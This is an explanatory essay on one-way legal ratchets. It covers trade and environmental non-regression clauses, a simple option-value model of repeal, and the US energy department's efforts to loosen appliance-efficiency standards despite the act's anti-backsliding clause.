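# The costs of one-way legal ratchets: correcting mistakes, adapting to change and keeping policy space

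## What is a one-way legal ratchet, and what could it cost?

A one-way legal ratchet is a rule that lets a legal level, such as a limit on factory emissions or the share of a bank that foreigners may own, move in only one direction, so that each step becomes the new minimum. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning backwards. Such rules are common in trade and investment treaties, and versions of them appear in environmental law, human rights law and a few national constitutions. A law that kept a minimum of decision-making power for humans, and barred later parliaments from handing that power to AI systems, would work the same way.

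Most law can be reversed. A parliament that passes a statute can ordinarily repeal it, and so can the next parliament, which many people would say is largely why we have elections. The French environmental lawyer Michel Prieur, in *Non-regression in environmental law*, quotes Thomas Paine's attack on any generation that claims the power of "binding and controlling posterity". Prieur nonetheless favours ratchets for the environment because he argues that repeal binds posterity too, since people who inherit weaker environmental laws also inherit a more degraded environment. Both positions have force, and much of the argument over ratchets is about whether bad laws or environmental damage are harder to undo.

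### Standstill, ratchet and non-regression

The European Commission gives an example in *Services and investment in EU trade deals* (2016). A state commits in a trade agreement to allow 30 per cent foreign ownership of domestic companies. Its government later voluntarily allows 40 per cent, but then reconsiders.

Under a standstill rule, which forbids falling below the level in force on a fixed date, the state can return to the 30 per cent it promised whenever it likes, but it cannot go lower. Under a ratchet, 40 per cent becomes the new minimum, and the state owes it to its treaty partner for as long as the treaty lasts. The state is bound to the extra ten points because it tried them, even though nobody negotiated them.

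The two rules differ in their reference level, which is the past or present level used to judge whether a change is a step back. A standstill rule keeps the reference level where it was on a chosen date, while a ratchet raises it whenever the law moves up. A few words in the text can determine which rule applies. CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, lets each side amend its listed restrictions on foreign investors as long as the amendment doesn't make them less consistent with the treaty's obligations. The text, which Lewik reproduces, compares the amended measure with the measure "as it existed immediately before the amendment", which makes the rule a ratchet. If the comparison were with the measure as it existed on the day the treaty took effect, the rule would be a standstill. The Australia–EU trade agreement has a standstill for tariffs. In the text published by DFAT,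 Australia's foreign affairs and trade department, neither side may increase the customs duties that the agreement's schedules set as base rates.

Non-regression rules, which come from environmental and human rights law, forbid governments to weaken an existing protection, either absolutely or unless they can justify it. Pecchioli (2024), in *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene*, defines the environmental version as a requirement that existing legal guarantees should not diminish over time and should improve where possible. Human rights lawyers tend to call much the same idea "non-retrogression". In practice, "existing" usually means the law in force just before the change, so most non-regression rules are ratchets with respect to their reference level. Unlike the trade ratchet, many of them let a government weaken a protection if it can justify doing so.

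### One device, opposite aims

A trade ratchet moves the law towards fewer restrictions on foreign firms, whereas an environmental or social ratchet moves it towards more protection and usually more regulation. The Commission wants a trade ratchet because treaty commitments normally record how open a market already is, and a ratchet keeps that record current as countries open further by themselves. The Commission adds that states keep the right to regulate without discriminating, for example by setting capital requirements for banks.

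The same treaty can contain both kinds of ratchet, as does the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific. According to Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for Investment?*, each member listed its existing restrictions on foreign services and investment and promised not to make them more restrictive. The CPTPP also has a clause against weakening environmental law, one of many catalogued in *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023). A member government may therefore loosen a listed ownership limit but not tighten it. It may also tighten a pollution law, but could face a claim if it loosens one to attract trade or investment. A democratic objection to ratchets applies to both clauses unless someone can show a relevant difference between them.

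Mitchell and Munro trace the environmental non-regression clause to different worries in trade and environmental law. In the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1992, the worry was that American factories would move to Mexico to save on environmental compliance. In the trade agreement that the United States and Jordan signed in 2000, the worry was that a country might promote its exports by relaxing its rules on how firms make things. Environmental lawyers took up the idea later, around the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012, out of concern about backsliding on climate and biodiversity. By Mitchell and Munro's count, more than 150 states have accepted a non-regression clause in at least one investment agreement. Among environmental treaties, they found the idea only in a Latin American agreement of 2018, as a guiding principle.

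### What makes a rule bind hard

Two rules that forbid the same step back can differ enormously in what they do to a government that wants to take it.

Some rules are absolute. InforMEA's *Non-Regression and Progression*, a glossary entry on a UN portal for environmental treaties, describes a principle that prohibits any recession of environmental law and makes its protective norms "non-revocable". Other rules contain a justification test, which allows a step back if the government shows good reasons. Hungarian constitutional doctrine, as Sulyok (2023) describes it, lets the legislature weaken environmental protection only where this is strictly necessary to enforce a competing human right or a constitutional objective, and only in proportion to that aim. *General Comment No. 19* (2008), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which oversees the main treaty on social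 rights, sets a longer test. There is a strong presumption against deliberate cuts to social security, and the state must prove that it carefully considered every alternative. The committee then asks, among other things, whether the people affected genuinely participated in examining the proposals, whether the cut discriminates, whether it leaves anyone below a minimum essential level, and whether it was independently reviewed at the national level.

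The environmental clauses in trade and investment treaties mostly make no exception for governments that weaken protections for a good reason. Mitchell and Munro point out that the clauses treat a cut made to rescue public finances no differently from one made to please industry. But they apply only where the weakening encourages trade or investment.

A ratchet's strength also depends on whom it binds. If a statute forbids an agency to relax its own standards, the legislature can still repeal the statute, so the ratchet lasts only as long as a majority supports it. A constitutional doctrine like Hungary's binds the legislature too. A treaty binds the whole state, including future parliaments and officials at every level. In Viet Nam, the CPTPP took effect in January 2019 and its ratchet three years later. The WTO Center's *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle* (2022)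 records that the trade ministry then wrote to other ministries and to provincial and city authorities, telling them to watch for the ratchet when they amend rules or license investors. A state can get out of a treaty by renegotiating it or leaving, as Canada did when it announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in December 2011.

A ban on lowering standards may have little effect if nobody can enforce it. NAFTA's original clause said that a party "should not" relax environmental measures to attract investment, and that wording kept the clause out of dispute settlement. Its successor, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, uses "shall", and a member state that wins a case can retaliate economically. Some investment treaties go further and let private investors bring claims, although Mitchell and Munro (2023) knew of no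 investor who had based a claim directly on a non-regression clause. Enforcement is weak at the UN social rights committee, which reviews reports from governments. Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, found that the committee's published reviews of states mentioned the doctrine of non-retrogression only nine times in the five years after the financial crisis of 2007–08, a period of heavy cuts to social spending. Warwick attributes this to confusion within the doctrine, which the committee has worded in nine different ways.

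Whether a change counts as a step back can depend on what the rule measures. Warwick adopts a distinction between retrogression in the law and retrogression in what people actually enjoy. Repealing a guarantee of social housing is retrogression in the law, and a lawyer can see it from the draft bill. If the guarantee stays but the need for housing outgrows the stock, people are worse off even though the law has not changed. The choice of unit causes problems even within a single statute. Australia once defined its renewable energy target for 2020 both as 20 per cent of electricity and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. Demand turned out lower than forecast, and the legislature cut the second figure to 33,000 but kept the 20 per cent target. Mitchell and Munro show that the amendment was a regression when measured by the gigawatt-hour target but not by the percentage target.

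The consequences of breaking the rule depend on who enforces it. A constitutional court can typically annul the offending law, which keeps the old protection in place. An investment tribunal cannot do this, and Global Affairs Canada stresses that tribunals under the CPTPP can only award compensation. A government can then keep its new law if it pays, which a rich state may be willing to do and a poor one may not. The compensation could be large, as Mitchell and Munro expect investors who win under a non-regression clause to recover for all the harm they suffered, not only for the part that went beyond what was reasonable. The UN committee can criticise a government, and panels under the EU's trade agreements could, at least until recently, find a breach of the environmental clause, but their findings were not binding and only informed further talks.

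### Why governments tie their successors' hands

The case for a ratchet starts from distrust of later governments. They face elections, recessions and lobbies, and the benefits of relaxing a protection tend to arrive at once, while the harm comes later and falls on people with less political influence. Prieur adds that governments seldom announce a retreat. They simplify a procedure or revise a directive, and the public loses a right it may not have known it had. Each cut looks too small to be worth a public fight, but the cuts accumulate. In an essay that Tudor Rose published for Rio+20, Prieur and a co-author describe a vicious cycle in which weaker law leads to environmental damage, and the damage causes further economic and social problems. Some of the damage is also permanent, since a later parliament can restore the law that protected a wetland but cannot bring back a species that died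 out in the meantime. This is the best argument for treating a step back differently from a step forward, and it is much stronger for extinction than for a subsidy that a government could reinstate the following year.

### The costs

A one-way legal ratchet prevents governments from reversing a legal change, even if the change was unwise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such changes turn out to be mistakes, how often later governments would reverse them for bad reasons, and how much harm each does.

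The most obvious cost is that mistakes go uncorrected. Legislators rely on forecasts, and some forecasts are wrong. Where the rule forbids or penalises repeal, a law can stay in force whatever its merits, which is known as lock-in. A government that foresees this may decide not to act, which is known as chill. Chill can deter experiments as well as ambitious standards. The state in the Commission's example might never have tried 40 per cent had it known that it could not return to 30. When UN members discussed a general non-regression principle for the environment, New Zealand and Canada raised the concern that states would set lower standards at home to keep their freedom to change them. A government that acts under a ratchet gives up some of the options it would have kept by waiting. Economists use the term option value for the value of being able to decide later, once more is known.

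A law that was right when parliament passed it can also be out of date twenty years later. A cheaper way of controlling a pollutant may appear, or the climate may shift so that a reserve no longer covers the area where the animals live. A rule designed to stop backsliding may still treat changing the law in response as a breach.

A ratchet can also cause losses when the original policy was not a mistake and circumstances have not changed. Voters may come to want a different policy, such as more or less public ownership, and find that an earlier government has given up the power to adopt it. Trade lawyers use "policy space" to mean the range of measures a government can lawfully choose without breaching a commitment or paying for the breach. How much policy space a ratchet removes depends heavily on the exceptions and reserved sectors that negotiators write into a treaty's annexes.

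A ratchet may also protect the wrong thing. Law has to protect something that officials and judges can measure, so it often protects a proxy, such as school spending instead of what children learn. A ratchet on spending would keep the budget from falling even if the teaching got worse, and it would hinder a reform that taught children better for less money.

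## When does a ban on going back do more harm than good?

We can use a simple model to compare the harm and benefit of a ratchet in the same units. Suppose a parliament is considering a measure that would last for two five-year periods. With probability p, the measure is good and makes people better off by 10 units per period. Otherwise, it is bad and makes them worse off by 8 units per period. Nobody knows which it is when parliament votes, but everyone knows by the end of the first period. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

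If a parliament can repeal freely, and always keeps good measures and repeals bad ones, a good measure gains 20 units over the two periods and a bad one loses 8. The expected value of passing the measure is then 20p − 8(1 − p). Under an absolute ratchet, a bad measure stays for both periods and loses 16, so the expected value is 20p − 16(1 − p).

If p is 0.4, the expected value is +3.2 when parliament can stop the measure and −1.6 when it can't. The measure will probably turn out badly, but it is worth trying only if parliament can stop it. The ratchet raises the break-even chance of success from 0.29 to 0.44. A sensible government facing a ratchet would therefore turn down every measure whose chance of success lies between those two figures. This chill would occur even if the government were neither timid nor afraid of lawsuits.

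The measure loses 0.8 units on average in the first period, with or without a ratchet. With free repeal, it gains 4 units on average in the second period, because parliament keeps it only if it works. Under the ratchet, it loses another 0.8. The trial is therefore worth making only because parliament can learn from it and act on the result. Being able to repeal the law matters more the longer the law would last. Over ten periods instead of two, the chance of success needed to break even falls to 0.07 with free repeal but stays at 0.44 under the ratchet.

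### The value of deciding later

Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s, mostly for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as cutting a ring road through the public forests around Paris. In the version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, a planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and choose again later, once the benefits are known. Option value is then

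E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value and both choices concern the second period. In words, it is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, minus the result of the best choice made beforehand. It can't be negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk.

In the model with p at 0.4, a parliament that chooses after the first period can expect 4 units from the second. A parliament that had to choose in advance would let the measure lapse and get nothing, so the option value is 4. The ratchet eliminates this option value and also makes parliament keep the measure at an expected loss of 0.8. Together, these effects lower the expected total by 4.8 units, from +3.2 to −1.6.

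The OECD names three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. A ratchet makes a decision irreversible by law rather than physically. If a parliament will learn nothing new about a measure, a ratchet on it destroys no option value. Irreversibility is also only one drawback among others, and Arrow and Fisher state explicitly that an irreversible action can still be the right one if its benefits are large enough.

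How the information arrives also matters. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann distinguish facts that people can discover only by going ahead from facts that they can discover without doing so. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. The model has so far assumed that parliament learns only by trying the measure. If it could learn just as much by waiting, perhaps because a neighbouring country has passed the same law, it could skip the first period and then pass the measure only if it is good. Waiting would then be worth 10p. When p is 0.4, that is 4 units, more than even a trial with free repeal, so the ratchet does no harm because parliament should wait in any case. The ratchet does harm when p is between 0.44 and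 0.62, because parliament should then act at once if it can repeal the measure but wait if it can't. At p = 0.5, acting at once is worth 6 with free repeal and only 2 under a ratchet, while waiting is worth 5.

Parliament may also be able to start with a pilot. Suppose a pilot covering a tenth of the country reveals everything that the full measure would, and the ratchet locks in only the pilot. At p = 0.4 the pilot is worth 3.4 units under the ratchet and 3.9 without it, so most of the harm disappears. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility generally favours policies on a smaller scale than a decision-maker who ignored the future would choose. Exceptions include cases where expanding a policy later carries a fixed cost. A pilot also does little for a measure that works only at full scale, such as a national currency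 reform.

Environmental protection is a complicated case because the damage that a policy prevents may itself be irreversible. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through an example in which ending the emissions of a pollutant costs society $2 billion. Each ton of the accumulated pollutant does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal odds. Conventional cost-benefit analysis shows a gain of $0.5 billion from acting now. But if none of the cost is recoverable, waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because the harm may turn out to be low. If reversing the policy would recover 90 per cent of the cost, acting now is better by $98 million. Repeal would recover much of the cost if it consists of yearly spending that would then stop, but an absolute ratchet would rule out repeal. Someone who wants environmental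 protection soon therefore has a reason to want it to be reversible.

The same example also shows the opposite effect. Pindyck assumed that 2 per cent of the pollutant disperses each year. If only 1 per cent disperses, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million even if none of the cost can be recovered.

### When later governments repeal good laws

The calculation so far assumes that parliament always repeals bad measures and keeps good ones. The case for ratchets rests on the suspicion that it won't. Suppose that without a ratchet a later parliament repeals a good measure with probability q, perhaps because an industry lobbied for it. The expected value with free repeal then falls by 10pq, the expected second-period benefit lost, while the value under the ratchet does not change.

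Take a measure that is probably good, with p at 0.7, and let q be 0.5. Free repeal is now worth 8.1 units and the ratchet 9.2. In general the ratchet is better when

10pq > 8(1 − p).

The left side is the expected loss from wrongful repeal, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a bad measure. At p = 0.7, the ratchet is better only if q exceeds 0.34, meaning that later parliaments would repeal more than a third of good laws. At p = 0.4, no value of q is high enough. Even if parliament were certain to repeal the measure after one period, a ratchet would only prolong a measure that loses 0.8 units a period on average.

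Assuming that parliaments always repeal bad laws overstates the value of free repeal. Bad laws often have beneficiaries who defend them, and parliaments are busy. If parliament would repeal a bad measure only half the time, the ratchet gives up half as much, and at p = 0.7 it is better once q exceeds 0.17. In the extreme case where parliament is as likely to repeal a good law as a bad one, a ratchet is better for any measure with a positive expected value, however rare repeal is. Evidence that parliaments are more likely to repeal bad laws than good ones counts against a ratchet, but the mere fact that they repeal many laws does not.

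Wrongful repeal may also cause a permanent loss, such as the extinction of a species. Call this extra loss L. The condition becomes

pq(10 + L) > 8(1 − p).

With L at 30 and p at 0.7, the ratchet is better even when the risk of backsliding is fairly small (q above about 0.09). But a large L does not make a doubtful measure worth locking in. At p = 0.4, the ratcheted measure still loses 1.6 units on average, so parliament would do better to pass nothing unless the species would die out without the law.

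### When a simple minimum is the best rule

The model compares free repeal with a complete ban, but a rule can also remove only some of later governments' choices. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) asked which choices a rule should remove. Their main example is a person who plans to save but knows they will be tempted to spend. Forbidding all later choice would stop the overspending, but it would also prevent the person from responding to anything they learn in the meantime, such as an unexpected need for money.

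Formally, the person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving, k. When making the plan, the person wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ is the strength of the present need, which the person does not yet know. When the time comes, the person maximises θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The number β is below 1, and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

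Amador and colleagues proved that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted person with the larger need θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and the largest need anyone could have is 1.5. A tempted person whose need is above 1.2 then spends more than any real need could justify, because they act as if their need were above 1.5. Letting such people choose freely gains nothing, so the rule should hold them all to the same minimum. The best minimum also binds people whose needs are slightly below 1.2, and it rises as the temptation gets stronger.

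Amador and colleagues showed that a minimum alone is the best rule if, among the people it leaves free, larger needs do not become rare too quickly. Precisely, θf′(θ)/f(θ) must never fall below −(2 − β)/(1 − β) for these people, where f is the density of needs, or how common each one is. At β = 0.8 the limit is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in need. At β = 0.5 the limit is −3. The condition is therefore easier to meet when the temptation is milder. If it fails, a rule that also forbids some intermediate amounts does better, because more people respond by saving more than respond by spending more.

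The result also applies to governments. Amador and colleagues describe a society that writes a fiscal constitution for a government that knows more than the public about the need for services but tends to overspend. The best constitution always limits spending, and under the same condition a simple cap is enough. A similar argument could apply to a government that knows what a pollution rule costs but is too willing to relax it. The equivalent of the spending cap would then be a minimum level of protection.

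This is a good argument for a legal floor, but it supports a standstill better than a ratchet. The designer sets the floor according to how biased later governments are and how much their circumstances vary, and has no reason to raise it because one government goes above it for a while. Under a ratchet, every such step raises the floor and removes the freedom that made a simple minimum attractive. Amador and colleagues extended their result to many periods by assuming that needs in one period are unrelated to needs in the next. If needs persist, a past choice is evidence about present circumstances and may justify a floor that depends on it.

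The other assumptions are also demanding. The theory assumes that only the later decision-maker can observe the need, that the rule-maker can't use payments to influence the decision, and that everyone knows the direction of the bias. A floor under environmental protection makes sense if later governments are too lax, but a designer who thought they could just as easily be too strict would have no reason to restrict them on one side only. The theory also assumes that needs have an upper limit. Without one, Amador and colleagues found cases in which complete freedom is best, since an extreme request might reflect an extreme need. Most importantly, the theory assumes that the planner's preferences are the right ones.

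### Letting some repeals through

If outsiders can check whether a government has good reasons for a repeal, a justification test like Hungary's can be used to try to separate sound repeals from wrongful ones. Suppose a court lets through 75 per cent of sound repeals and stops 80 per cent of wrongful ones. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.5, the measure is worth 10.3 units, compared with 8.1 under free repeal and 9.2 under the ratchet. The court makes mistakes in both directions, but it still prevents most of the erosion and allows most errors to be corrected.

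The advantage depends on the court's accuracy. The table keeps q at 0.5 throughout and also covers a court that decides by tossing a coin.

| Rule | Doubtful measure (p = 0.4) | Promising measure (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Free repeal | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Absolute ratchet | −1.6 | 9.2 |
| Test that passes 75% of sound repeals and stops 80% of wrongful ones | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Test that passes half of all repeals at random | −0.2 | 8.65 |

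A court that decides by tossing a coin always produces a result halfway between free repeal and the ratchet, so one of those two must be better. With such a court, parliament should not try the doubtful measure at all. For the promising measure, a court that is equally accurate on both kinds of repeal has to be right about 59 per cent of the time to improve on the ratchet. For the doubtful measure, the best alternative is free repeal, and the court has to be right about 71 per cent of the time to improve on it.

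Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add audits to the theory. An official who wants to spend too much can request an audit, which reveals the true need at a cost. If audits are cheap enough and worth using at all, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The official chooses freely up to the limit and can exceed it only after an audit shows that more is needed. Audits also stop officials with smaller needs from passing them off as larger ones. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, find the same structure in World Trade Organization rules, under which governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must show special circumstances to exceed it.

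If audits are more expensive, the best rule may audit only middling requests. This works only if the rule-maker will stick to a decision even after an audit has shown it to be inefficient. Otherwise, a limit with an escape clause is again the best way to use audits. Halac and Yared assume that audits are perfectly accurate. They expect their results to hold if audits make small errors, but note that a sufficiently inaccurate audit would amount to burning money.

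### What the two-period model leaves out

The 10.3 units above do not include the legal fees, delay and officials' time that each review involves. For the promising measure, parliament attempts a repeal, sound or wrongful, 65 per cent of the time. The test therefore does better than the ratchet only if each review takes up less than about 1.7 units, or about a sixth of what a good measure brings in one period.

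Governments also adapt to the rule, and ministries that know the test will learn to write reports that pass it. If the court lets through 90 per cent of sound repeals but also 70 per cent of wrongful ones, the value of the test falls to 8.9 units, below that of the ratchet. Governments can get around a ratchet too, by dismissing the inspectors who enforce a law they can't repeal. If half of the wrongful weakening continues this way while the ratchet still blocks every sound repeal, the ratchet is worth 7.45 units, less than having no rule. For the promising measure, the ratchet must stop at least 69 per cent of wrongful weakening to be worth having.

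The model also assumes that everyone comes to agree on whether the measure was good, but often they don't. A union may count a limit on foreign ownership of banks as +10 while a business federation counts it as −8, and five years of experience may change neither view. The union would then see repeal as erosion and the federation would see it as correction, so there is no agreed value of q. A ratchet then favours whichever side got its law passed first, which may not be the side that is right more often.

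## Do these rules keep mistaken laws in force?

In the two-period model, repeal was either free or impossible. Some real ratchets forbid repeal, but others only make it expensive. US law forbids the energy department to weaken its efficiency standards for appliances, even if it decides that a standard was a mistake. Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic cut their subsidies for renewable energy, and investors then sued them for compensation.

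### Standards that can only get stricter

Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, the US Department of Energy sets national standards that limit the energy used by more than 60 categories of product, including refrigerators, water heaters and industrial pumps. Each standard must achieve the largest improvement in efficiency that is technologically feasible and economically justified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). A standard is economically justified if its benefits exceed its burdens, which the department judges by seven factors in the act.

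The act then forbids the department to weaken a standard. *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, reproduces the text, under which the energy secretary "may not prescribe any amended standard which increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a covered product, or which lowers its minimum efficiency. Lawyers call this the anti-backsliding clause. Since 2007 the act has also required the department to review each standard, typically within six years of its last change. A review can only tighten a standard or leave it unchanged. Outsiders can also petition for a stricter standard, but not a looser one.

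The ban applies from the day the department publishes a standard. In the leading case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, the department had published a strict standard for air conditioners and then, under a new president, tried to replace it with a weaker one before manufacturers had to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) quotes the federal appeals court's ruling that the clause restricts the department's power to weaken a standard at any point after publication.

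Manufacturers usually have three or five years to comply, so the department gives up its power to reverse a standard before anyone has had to buy an appliance that meets it. In the model, parliament could learn from the first period, but here the commitment comes before that period begins. Publication therefore matters a great deal. In 2016 officials signed four standards, for portable air conditioners and other equipment, but the department did not publish them. California and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and the department issued them in January 2020 after a court ordered it to.

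### How a standard can turn out to be wrong

The department has to estimate the costs and benefits of a standard in advance, looking 30 years ahead. Its estimates depend on assumptions about energy prices, the models manufacturers will offer, how soon people replace an old appliance and how much they use the new one. A tariff or a material shortage can also raise the price of an appliance after the standard is final.

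In 2016 the department estimated that the most efficient option it was considering for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads of energy over 30 years. A quad is about 1 per cent of the energy the United States uses in a year. In 2021 the department cut the estimate to 0.25 quads because it had new information about the pumps already on sale. This drop of a third doesn't prove that any pump standard was a mistake, since a smaller saving may still be worth its cost.

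A standard can also harm many consumers even if it benefits them on average. The department's analysis of its 2012 dishwasher standard found that 19 per cent of consumers would pay more over the life of a standard-sized machine. In the air-conditioner dispute, the manufacturers' trade institute argued that lower energy bills would not make up for the higher price in enough states. According to Supply House Times' *Air conditioner standard set at 13 SEER*, the institute expected people to keep older, less efficient machines, and some poor or elderly people to go without. The clause would have kept the standard in force even if the institute had been right.

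Standards can also be too lax. The clause lets the department correct these mistakes, but the department is slow. It has said that it typically needs at least three years to amend a standard, and in 2021 it reported that 33 rulemakings, roughly half of its inventory, had missed a legal deadline. At least some standards are therefore out of date because of delay, and abolishing the clause would not help with those.

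### The department's way round the clause

On 12 May 2025 the department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations. Twenty-four of the actions concerned energy and water efficiency standards. They were 21 proposed rules, a request for information and two final rules that have since taken effect. One final rule repealed the definition of a showerhead, and the other ended coverage of a group of miscellaneous gas products.

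The department offered two main arguments that the clause did not block its plans. The more ambitious one is that the clause protects only the levels that Congress wrote into the act. The department could then loosen any standard it had tightened, as long as it did not go below the original statutory level. It used this argument in its proposal on external power supplies, the adapters that come with small electronic devices. In effect, the department claims that the clause is a standstill rather than a ratchet, with a reference level that Congress set decades ago in some cases.

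Legal Planet calls this reading strained. The clause refers to what is "allowable" or "required", without distinguishing limits set by Congress from those set by the department. The next subsection of the act uses the word "maximum" about the department's own standards, and says that they must improve efficiency. If Congress had meant to protect only its own numbers, it could easily have said so. The act also covers products for which Congress never set a number, and for those the clause could only refer to the department's standards.

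The department's other argument, which bears on this last objection, is that the clause does not apply to products that the department, rather than Congress, brought under the act. Its proposal on battery chargers (Federal Register, 2025) asked for comments on whether the clause covered them, given that they "have no statutory minimum standard". If courts accepted this argument, the clause would not cover the products that are awkward for the first one. But the act lets the secretary classify further products as "covered products", the same term the clause uses, so the text seems to favour the critics here too. Beveridge & Diamond's *Coalition of U.S. States and Cities Lays Groundwork for Legal Challenge* reports that the department has also claimed it can withdraw a product's covered status without breaching the clause.

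The *Abraham* ruling is hard to reconcile with the first argument. The department has a better case on water. In *Louisiana v. Department of Energy*, another federal appeals court reasoned that Congress had let the department regulate the water use of showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, but not of dishwashers or washing machines. If that is right, the department never had the power to set water standards for dishwashers and washing machines. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service knew of no lawsuit against the May 2025 proposals, most of which were not yet final. Its August 2026 report still describes the two arguments as the department's claims and cites no ruling on either.

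Several standards have been challenged in court for other reasons. In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling that had upheld the 2023 standards for home furnaces and commercial water heaters. Neustater, Welling and Mann (2026) explain in *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* that the government had changed sides and now agreed with the gas associations that the standards rested on a misreading of the act. The standards stay in force while the lower court reconsiders. In August 2026 an appeals court struck down the standards for stoves and ovens because the department had used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial rules. According to KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens*, the judges also faulted the department for not considering whether more complex appliances would be less reliable or cost more.

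The clause presumably does not protect a standard that a court has annulled, so a government that can't repeal a standard has a reason to stop defending it in court. Litigation is an erratic way to correct mistakes, because a court may annul a good standard over a procedural error or uphold a bad one because officials followed the rules. Court cases are also rare. Neustater and colleagues count only about a dozen federal court disputes over appliance standards in more than four decades.

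An automatic expiry date would be another way around the ban on weaker standards. If a standard lapsed, the secretary could argue that nobody had prescribed a weaker one. In April 2025 a presidential order directed the department to add expiry dates, as far as the law permits, to many of its regulations, including those under several of the appliance statutes. The department issued a rule to carry out the order but withdrew it on 9 July 2026 after public objections. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* notes that an identical proposal was still pending.

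### Congress is not bound

The clause binds the energy department, but Congress can override it by passing a law. In 2025 Congress passed three resolutions, all signed by the president, revoking stricter standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. It used the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast procedure for cancelling recent agency rules. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorises it. The department, previously barred from loosening these standards, is now partly barred from tightening them, so if the cancelled standards were good ones, the mistake will be hard to correct.

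Changing the clause itself has proved more difficult. H.R. 4626, which the House of Representatives passed on 24 February 2026, would let the secretary revoke a standard in response to a petition. The secretary would assess whether the standard raises costs for consumers, fails to save much energy, is not technologically feasible, or has made the product unavailable to some consumers. The bill went to a Senate committee. Similar bills in the two previous Congresses did not become law.

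The Congressional Research Service sets out five options for reform, and most of them would not deal with lock-in.

| Option | Could the department undo a standard? | In H.R. 4626? |
|---|---|---|
| Require a minimum amount of energy savings | No, this only blocks new standards with small savings | Yes |
| Allow revocation, on petition or at the secretary's initiative | Yes | Yes, on petition |
| Abolish the six-year review | No, standards would just change less often | Yes |
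| Require a later review using real-world data | Not unless Congress also allows revocation | Yes, with compulsory revocation of standards that fail |
| Keep the six-year review but let it end in revocation | Yes | No |

Requiring a minimum amount of energy savings is a crude way to avoid mistakes. The Congressional Research Service applied a threshold of 0.3 quads over 30 years to the 26 standards that the department amended between 2013 and 2017. The threshold would have stopped 14 of them, which together accounted for only 8 per cent of the energy savings. But a standard that saves little energy can still be worthwhile if it also costs little. The department expected its standard for ceiling-fan lights to save just 0.049 quads and to reduce the value of manufacturers' future cash flow by about 3 or 4 per cent, and it judged the standard worthwhile.

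The department cannot change the act, but in July 2026 it proposed internal rules that would make standards harder to tighten. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that a stricter standard would have to cut energy use by 10 per cent or save 2 quads over 30 years. The department would presume that a standard was unjustified if it raised the installed cost by more than 10 per cent or left more than 20 per cent of consumers worse off. It would have to follow binding procedures to tighten standards but would keep more flexibility to deregulate.

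In its announcement, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), the Department of Energy promises a permanent change, but another administration could reverse it. The department adopted a similar threshold in 2020 and dropped it in 2021 without using it. The internal rules have gone back and forth with each change of president, while most of the standards have stayed the same, which is roughly what supporters of the clause wanted.

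### Were the standards mistakes?

The energy department found each of these standards economically justified when it adopted them, but it now says that many are not. Changes in prices or technology can justify a new view. The secretary gave two reasons in the battery-charger proposal: a tentative finding that the current rules were not economically justified, and their inconsistency with "a policy of maximally reducing regulatory burdens". The second reason would apply equally to a standard that worked well. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Comment* (2025), on a proposal about commercial clothes washers, asked the department to clarify the economic analysis behind its plans. Unless the department shows which forecasts failed, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting mistakes or repealing good standards that it dislikes.

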